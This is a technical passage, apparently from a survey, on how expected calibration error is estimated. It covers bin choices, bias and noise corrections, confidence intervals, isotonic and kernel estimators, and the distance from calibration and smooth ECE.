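Equal-width bins work poorly for accurate networks. Suppose a classifier is right 99 percent of the time and its average confidence is also 0.99, which is 0.01 below 1. With 15 bins, any prediction below the top bin has a confidence at least 0.067 below 1, so at most 0.01/0.067, or 15 percent, of the predictions can lie there. The other 85 percent or more share the top bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Many of the lower bins are nearly empty. With few classes, some must be completely empty, because the top probability among K classes is at least 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.5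 for two.

Roelofs and colleagues observed this crowding in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They illustrated it using a beta distribution with parameters 2.8 and 0.05, which has about 93 percent of its mass in the highest of 15 equal-width bins.

Ten equal-mass bins would spread the crowded scores over nine bins, but the lowest bin would run from 0 to about 0.97. A detector that was underconfident at 0.5 and overconfident at 0.9 could look calibrated in that bin. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that equal-mass bins can become excessively wide where scores are sparse. Even so, Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations modelled on real networks that equal-mass bins came closer to the true error on average.

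Switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins can raise the ECE by separating errors that cancelled in a crowded bin, or lower it by merging sparse bins with opposite errors.

### Edges and ties

Scores exactly on the edge between two bins need a rule that assigns them to one bin. Guo and colleagues include a bin's upper edge and exclude its lower one. With two equal-width bins, the 300 items at 0.5 then join the 600 at 0.1, their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0.01. Under the opposite rule, they join the 100 items at 0.9, whose scores are also too high, and the ECE is 0.07. Taken literally, Guo and colleagues' rule also leaves a score of exactly 0 without a bin. This doesn't matter for top-class probabilities, which are never 0, but it does for yes/no scores, which can be. Kumar and colleagues include 0 in the lowest bin.

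Posocco and Bonnefoy soften the bin edges by splitting each item between two neighbouring bins, in proportion to how close its score is to each bin's centre. If the centres are 0.45 and 0.55, an item with a score of 0.5 counts half in each bin.

Tied scores are the difficulty with equal-mass bins. Dividing the thousand items into two bins of 500 splits the 600 that share a score of 0.1. If the tied items are in random order, the ECE is about 0.06. If their order depends on the outcomes, as it might in a file sorted by class, the ECE can be anything from 0.01 to 0.09. Keeping the tied items together gives bins of 600 and 400 and an ECE of 0.07, but the bins no longer have equal mass.

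Ties and edge scores are rare in the raw output of a neural network but very common when a language model states its confidence in words. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, three values made up at least 78 percent of the ratings. GPT-5.2 used 21 different values, and 42 percent of its ratings were 95.

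Dai and Wang then scored the same answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in several ways:

| Bins | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-mass | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.102 | 0.145 |

The highest figure for GPT-5.2 is twice the lowest. With ten equal-width bins, ratings of 95 and 100 share the top bin. With twenty bins, 95 lies exactly on an edge, so the two ratings share a bin only if each bin includes its lower edge.

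### Norms and thresholds in a sample

Replacing L1 with L2 usually changes a binned result only slightly. In an example with five predictions and two bins, TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error* gives 0.290 for L1, 0.292 for L2 and 0.317 for the maximum.

The sample version of the maximum norm, called maximum calibration error (MCE), is much less stable because it depends on a single bin, however few items that bin contains. With ten equal-width bins, adding one negative item with a score of 0.7 to the thousand puts that item in a bin by itself. The MCE rises from 0.10 to 0.70, while the ECE rises by less than 0.001. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves MCE out of its evaluation for this reason.

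A threshold removes small probabilities before the calculation. This matters when the metric covers every class probability rather than only the top one, because a network with many classes gives most of them a probability close to zero. These predictions have tiny gaps and lower the average, so removing them tends to raise it. Among the thousand items, a threshold of 0.2 would remove the 600 at 0.1, which have the smallest gap, and raise the ECE from 0.07 to (30 + 10)/400 = 0.10.

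### How binning changed the rankings in 2019

In the classic study of these choices, Nixon and colleagues varied five of them, with two options each: equal-width or equal-mass bins, top-class or all probabilities, separate or pooled classes, a threshold of 0.01 or none, and the L1 or L2 norm. They used each of the 32 resulting metrics to rank eight recalibration methods, all applied to one network for CIFAR-10.

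One of the 32 is their own adaptive calibration error (ACE). For each of K classes, it sorts the probabilities for that class into R equal-mass bins and averages the gaps:

ACE = (1/KR) Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|.

Here conf(r, k) is the mean probability for class k in bin r, and acc(r, k) is the share of items in the bin that belong to class k. The bins are unweighted because they all hold the same number of items. Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) is the same metric without the probabilities below a threshold.

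The rankings of the eight methods depended on both the bins and the threshold. Temperature scaling came first under the usual metric, top-class L1 ECE with equal-width bins, but fifth when only the bins changed, to equal-mass. The same change moved a version of temperature scaling tuned directly to minimise ECE from third to seventh, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, from fifth to second. Isotonic regression came last under ACE but third under TACE, which adds a threshold, while temperature scaling fell from third to seventh.

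These results are for one network, and the published table gives only the methods' ranking, so some changes in rank may reflect near-ties.

Nixon and colleagues also checked how well rankings agreed when they used 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 bins. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They therefore recommend equal-mass bins, although 0.59 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites later work by Ashukha and colleagues, who found that model rankings under ACE and TACE can also change with the bins and the threshold.

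A calibration method that shares its bins with the evaluation metric has an advantage that may have little to do with better probabilities. In another experiment, Nixon and colleagues tuned the temperature of an ImageNet network to minimise each metric separately, and evaluated the results with ordinary ECE, which uses equal-width bins. The average ECE was 0.032 after tuning on metrics with equal-width bins and 0.048 after tuning on metrics with equal-mass bins.

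### Software defaults and what to report

Many published ECE values depend on a library's default settings. TorchMetrics uses 15 equal-width bins and the L1 norm. netcal uses 10 equal-width bins, and PyHealth uses 20. LM-Polygraph's source code also sets 20. MAPIE defaults to 50 bins for both plain ECE and top-label ECE, which checks each predicted class separately. TorchUncertainty's *CalibrationError* wraps the TorchMetrics function but defaults to 10 bins, while its *ClasswiseCalibrationError* defaults to 15.

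Optional settings besides the choice of bins can change the ECE. netcal can ignore bins with fewer items than a chosen minimum. LM-Polygraph can rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On the thousand items, this would turn 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, and the ECE would double from 0.07 to 0.14.

Metric names are also unreliable. In netcal and *h-calibration*, ACE stands for average calibration error, which uses equal-width bins by default and gives every bin the same weight, regardless of how many items it holds. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* uses a version that averages only over non-empty bins, and finds it more sensitive to the number of bins than ECE. For the thousand items in ten equal-width bins, the average is 0.083 over the three occupied bins but 0.025 if the seven empty bins count as zeros.

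To make an ECE reproducible, a paper has to state which probabilities the ECE covers, the number of items, the number and type of bins, the norm, and any threshold or minimum bin size. If scores are rounded or often repeated, it also has to give the rule for bin edges and ties. For equal-mass bins, it has to state whether the edges come from the test items or from separate data, as they did for Kumar and colleagues. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* covers much of this in a short appendix. It specifies equal-mass bins, gives the formula for their number and the resulting 11 bins for 1,000 items, and reports that other rules lead to the same qualitative conclusions. Publishing the scores and outcomes is better still because it lets anyone recompute the ECE with other bins.

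## Why binned estimates are biased, and by how much

A binned estimate of calibration error can be too low or too high. Averaging within a bin lowers the ECE when overestimates and underestimates cancel. Sampling noise raises it, because the observed frequency in a bin almost never equals the true one and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error.

Kumar and colleagues proved that only the downward error remains with unlimited data. With the L1 norm, errors cancel within a bin only if the gap changes sign there, so none cancel if a detector is overconfident at every score in the bin. Binning also underestimates the L2 error when the gap varies only in size, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares.

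### What a perfectly calibrated detector scores

The upward bias is easiest to see in a detector whose true calibration error is zero. Suppose it scores n items, and we divide them into B equal-mass bins of n/B items each. Suppose also that the scores in a bin are all close to p.

1. The number of positives in the bin varies like the number of heads in n/B tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The observed frequency therefore has a standard deviation of σ = √(Bp(1−p)/n).
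2. Unless the bin is very small, the difference between the observed frequency and p roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero.
3. The absolute value of such a difference averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.
4. ECE is the average of these absolute gaps over the bins. If p is similar in every bin,

expected ECE ≈ √(2Bp(1−p)/(πn)).

With p = 0.9 and 15 bins, this gives an expected ECE of 0.066 for 200 items and 0.009 for 10,000. The normal approximation works well even for the smaller sample, where an exact calculation for a bin of 13 items gives 0.068. The expected ECE halves when the number of items quadruples and doubles when the number of bins quadruples.

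More data does not reduce the bias if the number of bins grows just as fast. With 20 items in every bin, the formula gives 0.054 for p = 0.9, however large the test set is. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves in general that if the number of items per bin stays bounded, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model stays above some positive constant.

Calculating the bias of the L2 version doesn't require a normal approximation. The average squared gap in a bin of n_b items is the variance of the observed frequency, p(1−p)/n_b. The bin's weight is n_b/n, so each bin adds p(1−p)/n to the squared error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows that the total bias of the squared error is at most B/n. For a calibrated model with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bias is almost exactly B/(6n), since p(1−p) averages 1/6 over that range. With 15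 bins and 10,000 items, the squared error is 0.00025, which gives an L2 error of 0.016.

Noise biases the L1 norm less when the detector is miscalibrated. If the true gap in a bin is zero, noise adds 0.80σ to the absolute gap on average. It adds 0.17σ if the true gap equals σ, and only 0.02σ if the gap is 2σ, because noise then rarely reverses the gap's sign, and its positive and negative errors cancel. In the earlier example of a thousand items, with one bin per score, every gap is at least 2.5 standard deviations, so the ECE of 0.07 has almost no upward bias. But in the L2 norm, noise adds its full variance to the squared gap, whatever the gap's size.

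### Balancing the two errors

More bins reduce the error from averaging but increase the error from noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a bound on each. Their bounds assume that the true frequency changes by at most L times the difference between two scores. A perfectly calibrated detector has L = 1. For equal-width bins, the average distance between the ECE and the true L1 error is then at most

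(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

The first term bounds the error from averaging, and the second bounds the error from noise. Equal-mass bins have a similar bound with larger constants. Earlier analyses covered only equal-mass bins, and their noise term grew in proportion to B rather than √B.

The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The bound then shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many items. If L = 1, the best number of bins is about 13 for 200 items and 49 for 10,000.

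These numbers come from a worst-case bound, so they are only a rough guide. With 15 bins and 10,000 items, the noise term is 0.046, but the calibrated detector with p = 0.9 has an expected ECE of 0.009. L is also unknown in practice.

The cube-root rule does not suit every model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* tested several rules on four classifiers that predict whether an Amazon review is positive. The reference for each model was a bias-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for only two of the models. With √n bins, the estimates moved gradually closer to the reference as samples grew to 10,000 reviews, but the cube-root rule still left a noticeable bias for two models. With n/20 bins, the estimates stayed too high, as the formula predicts for bins of 20 items.

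Futami and Fujisawa find that binning does not benefit from a smoother relation between score and frequency, although smoothness normally makes the relation easier to estimate. Just replacing the scores in each of the B bins with their mean introduces an error of order 1/B, however smooth the relation is.

No estimator can be reliable for every population without some assumption about how smoothly the true frequency varies with the score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states this result for the squared L2 error of a detector whose scores cover some interval around 0.5. For any estimator and any sample size, there is a population for which the estimator's average is wrong by about 0.125 or more. In the difficult cases, the true frequency jumps up and down between neighbouring scores.

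All these results also assume that the labels are correct. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that annotators' mistakes add a bias that remains as the test set grows. Suppose an annotator mislabels 5 percent of positives and 5 percent of negatives. Among items that a perfectly calibrated detector scores at 0.9, the annotator will mark 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86 percent as positive, so the detector will look overconfident by 0.04. A majority vote among several annotators does not generally remove the bias.

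### Simulations with a known true error

The bias of an ECE on real data is unknown because the true error is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues therefore simulated data that resemble the output of real networks. They started with published outputs from ten image classifiers, four trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a beta distribution to the top-class probabilities and a rising curve to accuracy as a function of probability. Together, the two fits determine the true calibration error of the simulated data.

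They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the fits and used them to compute the bias of several estimators. They used the L2 norm throughout, so their figures do not carry over directly to the usual L1 ECE. The fits are also only approximate. The real ECEs ranged from 6 to 23 percent, and the simulated ones differed from them by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

Standard ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Even with 5,000 items, it could be 2 percent when the true calibration error was zero. With 200 items, an ECE of 12 percent could mean a true error of either 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed.

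Equal-mass bins did better than equal-width bins for every binned estimator on all three image collections, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where fewer scores are close to 1.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the bias leads to bad choices of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, they used fitted curves to find whether histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling gave the lowest true error. Selecting by standard ECE gave the same method for 3 of the 10 networks, about as often as choosing at random would. Selecting by their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, did so for 7 of the 10. Ten networks are a small sample, though, and the comparison may favour the sweep because it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is true of all the fitted curves.

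Small calibration errors are hard to detect. Roelofs and colleagues simulated evenly spread scores with varying amounts of miscalibration, using a test set to wrongly flag 5 percent of calibrated models. The test needed more than 10,000 items to detect a true error of 2 percent. With fewer than 500 items, it reliably detected only errors above 10 percent. The B/(6n) result makes this plausible, since with 15 bins and 10,000 items, noise alone produces an L2 error of 1.6 percent.

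Networks trained to reduce their own calibration error have the same problem, because they estimate that error from small batches. Roelofs and colleagues call this approach potentially flawed for batches of fewer than about 1,000 items. For a calibrated classifier with p = 0.9 and a batch of 128, the L1 formula gives an expected ECE of 0.08.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

The bias can affect rankings because it differs between models. The formula contains p(1−p), which is largest at 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The table shows the expected ECE of two perfectly calibrated classifiers, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. For simplicity, each gives its own accuracy as its confidence for every item, and the items are spread evenly over the bins.

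| Items | 15 bins, 90% right | 15 bins, 60% right | 100 bins, 90% right | 100 bins, 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.017 |

The less accurate classifier looks worse calibrated in every row, and the difference grows with the number of bins.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, derive the bias for the squared gap without assuming that all scores in a bin are equal. Let C be the confidence for an item, and let A be 1 if the predicted class is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a bin of n_b items, the bias is

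(Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(A, C))/n_b.

Binned estimates are less biased for accurate models for two reasons. Var(A) shrinks as accuracy approaches 1, and the covariance term is larger because these models' confidence is more closely related to whether their predictions are correct.

This bias can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of image classifiers, that differed in size and amount of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on ImageNet was almost linearly related to the error rate. But the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

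To reduce the problem, Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together. The set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the version of ECE, even when the ranking by ECE alone did.

### Subtracting the noise

ECE is biased upward because it uses the same outcomes to estimate the true frequency and to measure the gap. *V-ECE* (2026) separates the two steps by using held-out data, so that a poor estimate of the frequency can only lower the result. A simpler repair keeps the bins and subtracts the expected contribution of noise. Two meteorological papers from 2012, one by Bröcker and one by Ferro and Fricker, proposed it for the reliability term of the Brier score. With ȳ_b as the observed frequency in bin b, the corrected squared error is

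Σ_b (n_b/n) [(mean score in b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

Noise adds p(1−p)/n_b to the squared gap, but p is unknown. Replacing p with ȳ_b underestimates this term on average, because a sample varies less around its own mean than around the true mean. Dividing by n_b − 1 instead of n_b corrects this exactly.

In the thousand-item example, the correction lowers the reliability term from 0.0055 to 0.0050 and the L2 error from 0.074 to 0.070. The effect is larger with more bins or fewer items.

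The corrected value can be negative. This is unavoidable, because an estimate that is never negative can average zero for a calibrated detector only if it is always zero. The correction is undefined for a bin with a single item, and it removes only the noise, so errors that cancel inside a bin stay hidden.

Kumar and colleagues calculated how many items it takes to estimate the squared error of a binned model to within 50 percent of its true value, when no bin is much emptier than average. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number is proportional to B without the correction and to √B with it. Going from 1 bin to 100 therefore multiplies the number of items needed by about 100 without the correction and by about 10 with it. The correction reduces the data needed because the upward biases of the bins add up, whereas the random errors that remain after the correction partly cancel.

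The L1 norm has no equally simple correction, so Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by simulation. For each bin, they draw new frequencies from a normal distribution centred on the observed one, with variance ȳ_b(1−ȳ_b)/n_b. Their estimate of the bias is the average ECE of these simulated frequencies minus the original ECE, and they subtract this estimate from the original ECE. They offer no guarantee for this method, but on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 the corrected ECE was closer to the value from the full evaluation set than the uncorrected ECE was. The improvement was greatest with 100 bins or few items.

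The correction can change which model a user accepts. Kumar and colleagues looked for a recalibrated CIFAR-10 model with a calibration error below 1.5 percent. They varied how many distinct probabilities the model could output for each class, since more values preserve more information. With the corrected estimate, they could be confident that a model with 100 values met the limit. The uncorrected estimate allowed only 15 values, and the resulting model had a 13 percent higher Brier score.

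*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that also handles scores that vary within a bin. It takes the difference between outcome and score for each item, multiplies the differences for every pair of items in the same bin, and averages the products. The noise in different items is independent, so the products average to the squared gap with no upward bias, which allows the method to use more bins. Under an assumption like that of Futami and Fujisawa, the best number of bins for top-class probabilities grows like n^(2/5), which is about 40 for 10,000 items if the constant is 1. The cube-root rule gives about 22.

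### The monotonic sweep

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues limits the number of bins instead of adjusting the gaps. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, which they argue should hold for models trained by maximising likelihood. If a bin has a lower observed frequency than the bin below it, the likely cause is noise from having too few examples in each bin.

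The procedure starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time. It stops when the observed frequency falls from any bin to the next, and uses the previous number of bins. Suppose twelve items, sorted by score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Two bins have frequencies of 1/6 and 5/6, and three bins have 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With four bins, the frequencies are 1/3, 0, 1 and 2/3, which fall twice, so the procedure uses three bins.

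In the simulations modelled on real networks, the sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the noise-corrected estimate with equal-mass bins. Its advantage was largest in small samples, and its estimates varied less from sample to sample.

For perfectly calibrated models, the noise-corrected estimate instead had clearly lower bias than the sweep. The best number of bins in that case is four or fewer, and the sweep often chooses more. The sweep estimate also cannot be negative, so some upward bias always remains.

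The better estimator therefore depends on how well calibrated the detector already is. The sweep suits a network that hasn't been recalibrated and is probably off by several percentage points, especially when the test set is small. The noise correction suits a recalibrated detector, to check whether any error remains. The sweep assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, so the noise correction is safer where that might be false. Both had lower bias than standard ECE with equal-width bins, so Roelofs and colleagues describe the choice between them as to some degree "splitting hairs".

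### Intervals and a calibrated baseline

A bootstrap is the usual way to put error bars on an ECE. It draws n items from the test set with replacement, recomputes the ECE, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that covers, say, the middle 90 percent of the results. That range describes the spread of the estimates but does not correct their bias.

The bootstrap adds a second source of noise. Even if a detector is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin differs from the true one by chance, and the frequency in each resample differs by chance from the observed one. The two variances add, so the squared calibration error is on average about twice as large in the resamples as in an original sample. A confidence interval built from the resampled values can lie entirely above zero even though the true error is zero.

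Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true L2 error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. This happens because the corrected estimate's random error shrinks like 1/√n for a miscalibrated model but like 1/n for a calibrated model with a fixed number of bins, and the bootstrap does not adapt to the difference.

Their own interval uses a separate formula for each case. It includes zero whenever the corrected estimate is so small that noise could explain it, which means the test data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. The guarantee holds for large samples and requires the true frequency to vary smoothly with the score.

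A simulated calibrated baseline answers a simpler question: how large would the ECE be if these scores were perfectly calibrated? Silva Filho and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Keep the test items' scores as they are.
2. Give each item a new random outcome, which is positive with a probability equal to its score. With several classes, draw the class from the item's probability vector.
3. Compute the ECE from the new outcomes, with the same bins and settings as the original.
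4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated ECE exceeds the original one.

In their example, the observed ECE, averaged over the classes, was 0.179. Only 1.6 percent of the simulations with perfectly calibrated outcomes exceeded it, so the evidence of miscalibration is fairly strong, but much of the 0.179 could be noise. For the thousand items, the baseline averages 0.015 and exceeds 0.04 in fewer than 1 percent of simulations, so noise cannot explain an ECE of 0.07.

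The scores should stay fixed, because the simulated outcomes then have exactly the distribution that calibration implies. A related method, consistency resampling, bootstraps the scores before drawing outcomes for them, as *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) tried it with ECE on 10,000 artificial data sets of 250 predictions each. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reports that the method rejected calibrated models too often in experiments with ten classes. This is probably because a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, which share a bin, so fewer bins have any items and the simulated ECEs come out too low.

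The share of simulations that exceed the measured ECE depends on the sample size as well as the amount of miscalibration. With 50,000 items and 15 bins, a classifier with p = 0.9 has a baseline of about 0.004, so a true error of 0.01 is easy to detect even if it is too small to affect any decision. With 200 items, the baseline is 0.066, and an error of 0.05 can go undetected. Reporting the average baseline next to the ECE lets readers distinguish these cases.

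## Estimators that do without fixed bins

With fixed bins, a researcher must choose the number of bins before knowing how the true frequency varies with the score. Several estimators avoid this choice, most of them by making an assumption about that relationship.

### Isotonic regression

The CORP method of Dimitriadis and colleagues lets the data set the bins. Like the monotonic sweep, it assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Among all the curves that meet this condition, it uses the one that gives the lowest Brier score on the test items. This is isotonic regression, and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds the curve in three steps:

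1. Sort the items by score, and take each item's outcome, 0 or 1, as a first estimate of the frequency at its score. Items with equal scores share their average outcome.
2. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and replace both estimates with the average outcome of the merged group.
3. Repeat until no estimate is lower than the one before it.

The twelve items that illustrated the sweep had the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. PAV leaves the first item on its own, merges the next five into a group with a frequency of 1/5, and merges the last six into a group with a frequency of 5/6. The sweep also produced three bins, but with four items in each. On a reliability diagram, the CORP groups appear as horizontal segments.

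CORP measures miscalibration as the Brier score of the original scores minus the Brier score of the PAV estimates. It measures discrimination, its counterpart to resolution, as the uncertainty term minus the Brier score of the PAV estimates. These two parts are never negative, and they add up exactly:

BS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the thousand items, the observed frequencies of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80 already rise with the score, so PAV leaves them unchanged. Miscalibration is then 0.0055 and discrimination 0.0414, the same as the reliability and resolution terms.

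Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey. The ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast at the base rate. Miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the ensemble's score. Without it, the ensemble would have scored 0.200, better than the climatological forecast, which scored 0.234, or 0.212 without its own miscalibration.

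The typical error of the PAV curve shrinks like 1/n^(1/3) when the scores are all distinct, and faster, like 1/√n, when there are only a few distinct scores. Equal-mass binning can match the first rate if the number of bins grows like n^(1/3), but the PAV curve was closer to the true curve at every sample size in the simulations of Dimitriadis and colleagues.

If the true frequency decreases anywhere as the score rises, CORP underestimates the calibration error. Suppose half of all items have a score of 0.4 and a true frequency of 0.6, and the other half have a score of 0.6 and a true frequency of 0.4. PAV merges them into one group at 0.5. The estimated squared calibration error is then 0.03 instead of 0.04, and the average distance between the scores and the curve is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

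In small samples, overestimating miscalibration is the more common problem. PAV fits the curve to the same outcomes that the Brier score then uses, so the curve follows some of the noise. For instance, the frequency of 0 for the first of the twelve items is based on a single outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated detector will almost always have a miscalibration term above zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated detector's curve would typically stray from it.

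### Kernels and bandwidth

A kernel estimate replaces the bin with a weighted average centred on the score of interest. The estimated frequency at score t is

q̂(t) = Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ),

where the kernel K gives more weight to items whose scores are closer to t. With a Gaussian kernel the weights follow a bell curve, and its standard deviation is the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is 0.05, an item 0.05 away from t has 61 percent of the weight of an item at t, and an item 0.10 away has 14 percent. Binning is the special case in which K is 1 for two scores in the same bin and 0 otherwise.

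The estimate changes smoothly with t, so there are no bin edges to choose. It still assumes that the true frequency varies little within a bandwidth. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues note in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that choosing the bandwidth involves the same trade-off as choosing the bin width.

A bell-curve kernel centered near 0 or 1 puts some of its weight outside the range of possible scores. An estimator can reflect that weight back inside or use a kernel defined only on the allowed range. For whole probability vectors, *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) uses the Dirichlet kernel, which is defined on vectors that sum to 1. Unlike an estimate based on hard bins, the resulting estimate is differentiable, so a network can be trained to reduce it.

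Popordanoska and colleagues derive a bias that shrinks like 1/n. They assume that the variance of the kernel estimate shrinks at the same rate, which holds if the bandwidth stays fixed. But a fixed bandwidth leaves a smoothing error that more data cannot remove, and narrowing the bandwidth as n grows slows the fall in variance. More classes make the estimate harder because the vectors have more dimensions and each has fewer close neighbours.

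### Why the calibration error jumps

Part of the problem is that the true calibration error, which all these methods try to estimate, can change sharply when scores barely change. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an example with two equally common items, *a*, which is always negative, and *b*, which is always positive. A detector that gives both a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores move to 0.499 for *a* and 0.501 for *b*, the true frequencies at those scores are 0 and 1, so the true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499.

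The scores have barely changed, but the two items no longer have the same score, so their outcomes no longer average out. Binning does not reliably fix this, because the result depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With an even number, an edge at 0.5 separates the scores and the ECE is 0.499.

A neural network that gives nearly every item a different score may be in a similar position, so Błasiok and colleagues expect its true calibration error to greatly overstate how far it is from being calibrated. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where the discontinuities occur.

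### The distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the detector perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = min over calibrated g of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|,

where f(x) is the detector's score for item x and g(x) is the score that a calibrated detector would give it. In the example with *a* and *b*, moving both scores back to 0.5 changes each by 0.001, so the distance is 0.001. The distance cannot jump: *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that if the scores change by ε on average, the distance changes by at most ε.

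The distance is never larger than the true calibration error, because replacing every score with its true frequency is one way to reach a calibrated detector. It can be much smaller. Replacing the thousand items' scores with their true frequencies changes them by 0.07 on average. But if we could use other information about the items to raise 29 positives from 0.1 to 0.5, lower 42 negatives from 0.5 to 0.1, and lower 11 negatives from 0.9 to 0.5, the detector would be almost exactly calibrated with an average change of only 0.033.

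A predictor's distance from calibration can depend on information about the items that a table of scores and outcomes does not contain. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this limits every metric computed from scores and outcomes alone. They construct two populations with identical scores and outcomes, one at a distance of about α from calibration and the other at about α², where α can be arbitrarily small. Any such metric gives both populations the same value, even though their distances differ.

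Calibration distance is hard to compute even with access to the items. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible items. An efficient exact algorithm exists when all items are equally common and each has a fixed outcome.

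Researchers therefore approximate the lower distance, the smallest distance compatible with the scores and outcomes. Smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of it. This error is the largest possible average of w(p)(y − p), where each score p gets a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two scores never differ by more than the scores do. Without that last condition, the best weights would be 1 wherever the true frequency is above the score and −1 wherever it is below, and the result would be the true calibration error. With the condition, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the result for *a* and *b* is about 0.0005 instead of 0.499.

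Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the bin width to the ECE when bins are kept. On the population, the sum is always at least as large as the distance from calibration, while the ECE alone can be far below it. One bin for all thousand items gave an ECE of 0.01, but the sum is 1.01, which is too large to indicate good calibration. Ten bins give 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17. A small sum shows that a detector is close to calibrated, but with bins 0.10 wide the sum is too coarse to assess detectors that are off by a few percentage points.

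### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, combine a kernel with the idea of a distance. They smooth the residuals, yᵢ − pᵢ, rather than the outcomes:

smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt,

where K is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, reflected at 0 and 1, and the integral runs over all scores t from 0 to 1. Each item's residual is spread over the neighbouring scores, residuals of opposite sign cancel where they overlap, and the integral adds up what is left.

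A wider kernel causes more cancellation, so smECE(σ) never rises as σ grows. Exactly one σ therefore satisfies smECE(σ) = σ, and this value is the smooth ECE. Bisection can find it, and the user does not have to choose a bandwidth.

For the thousand items, the three scores are so far apart that kernels with a bandwidth of 0.07 hardly overlap. The smooth ECE is therefore 0.07, the same as the ECE with one bin per score. For *a* and *b*, with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the errors almost cancel and the smooth ECE is about 0.02.

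Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that, on the population, the smooth ECE is at least half the lower distance and at most twice its square root. A smooth ECE of 0.02 could therefore correspond to a lower distance anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.04. The limit on metrics that use only scores and outcomes makes a gap of this kind unavoidable for the distance to calibration itself.

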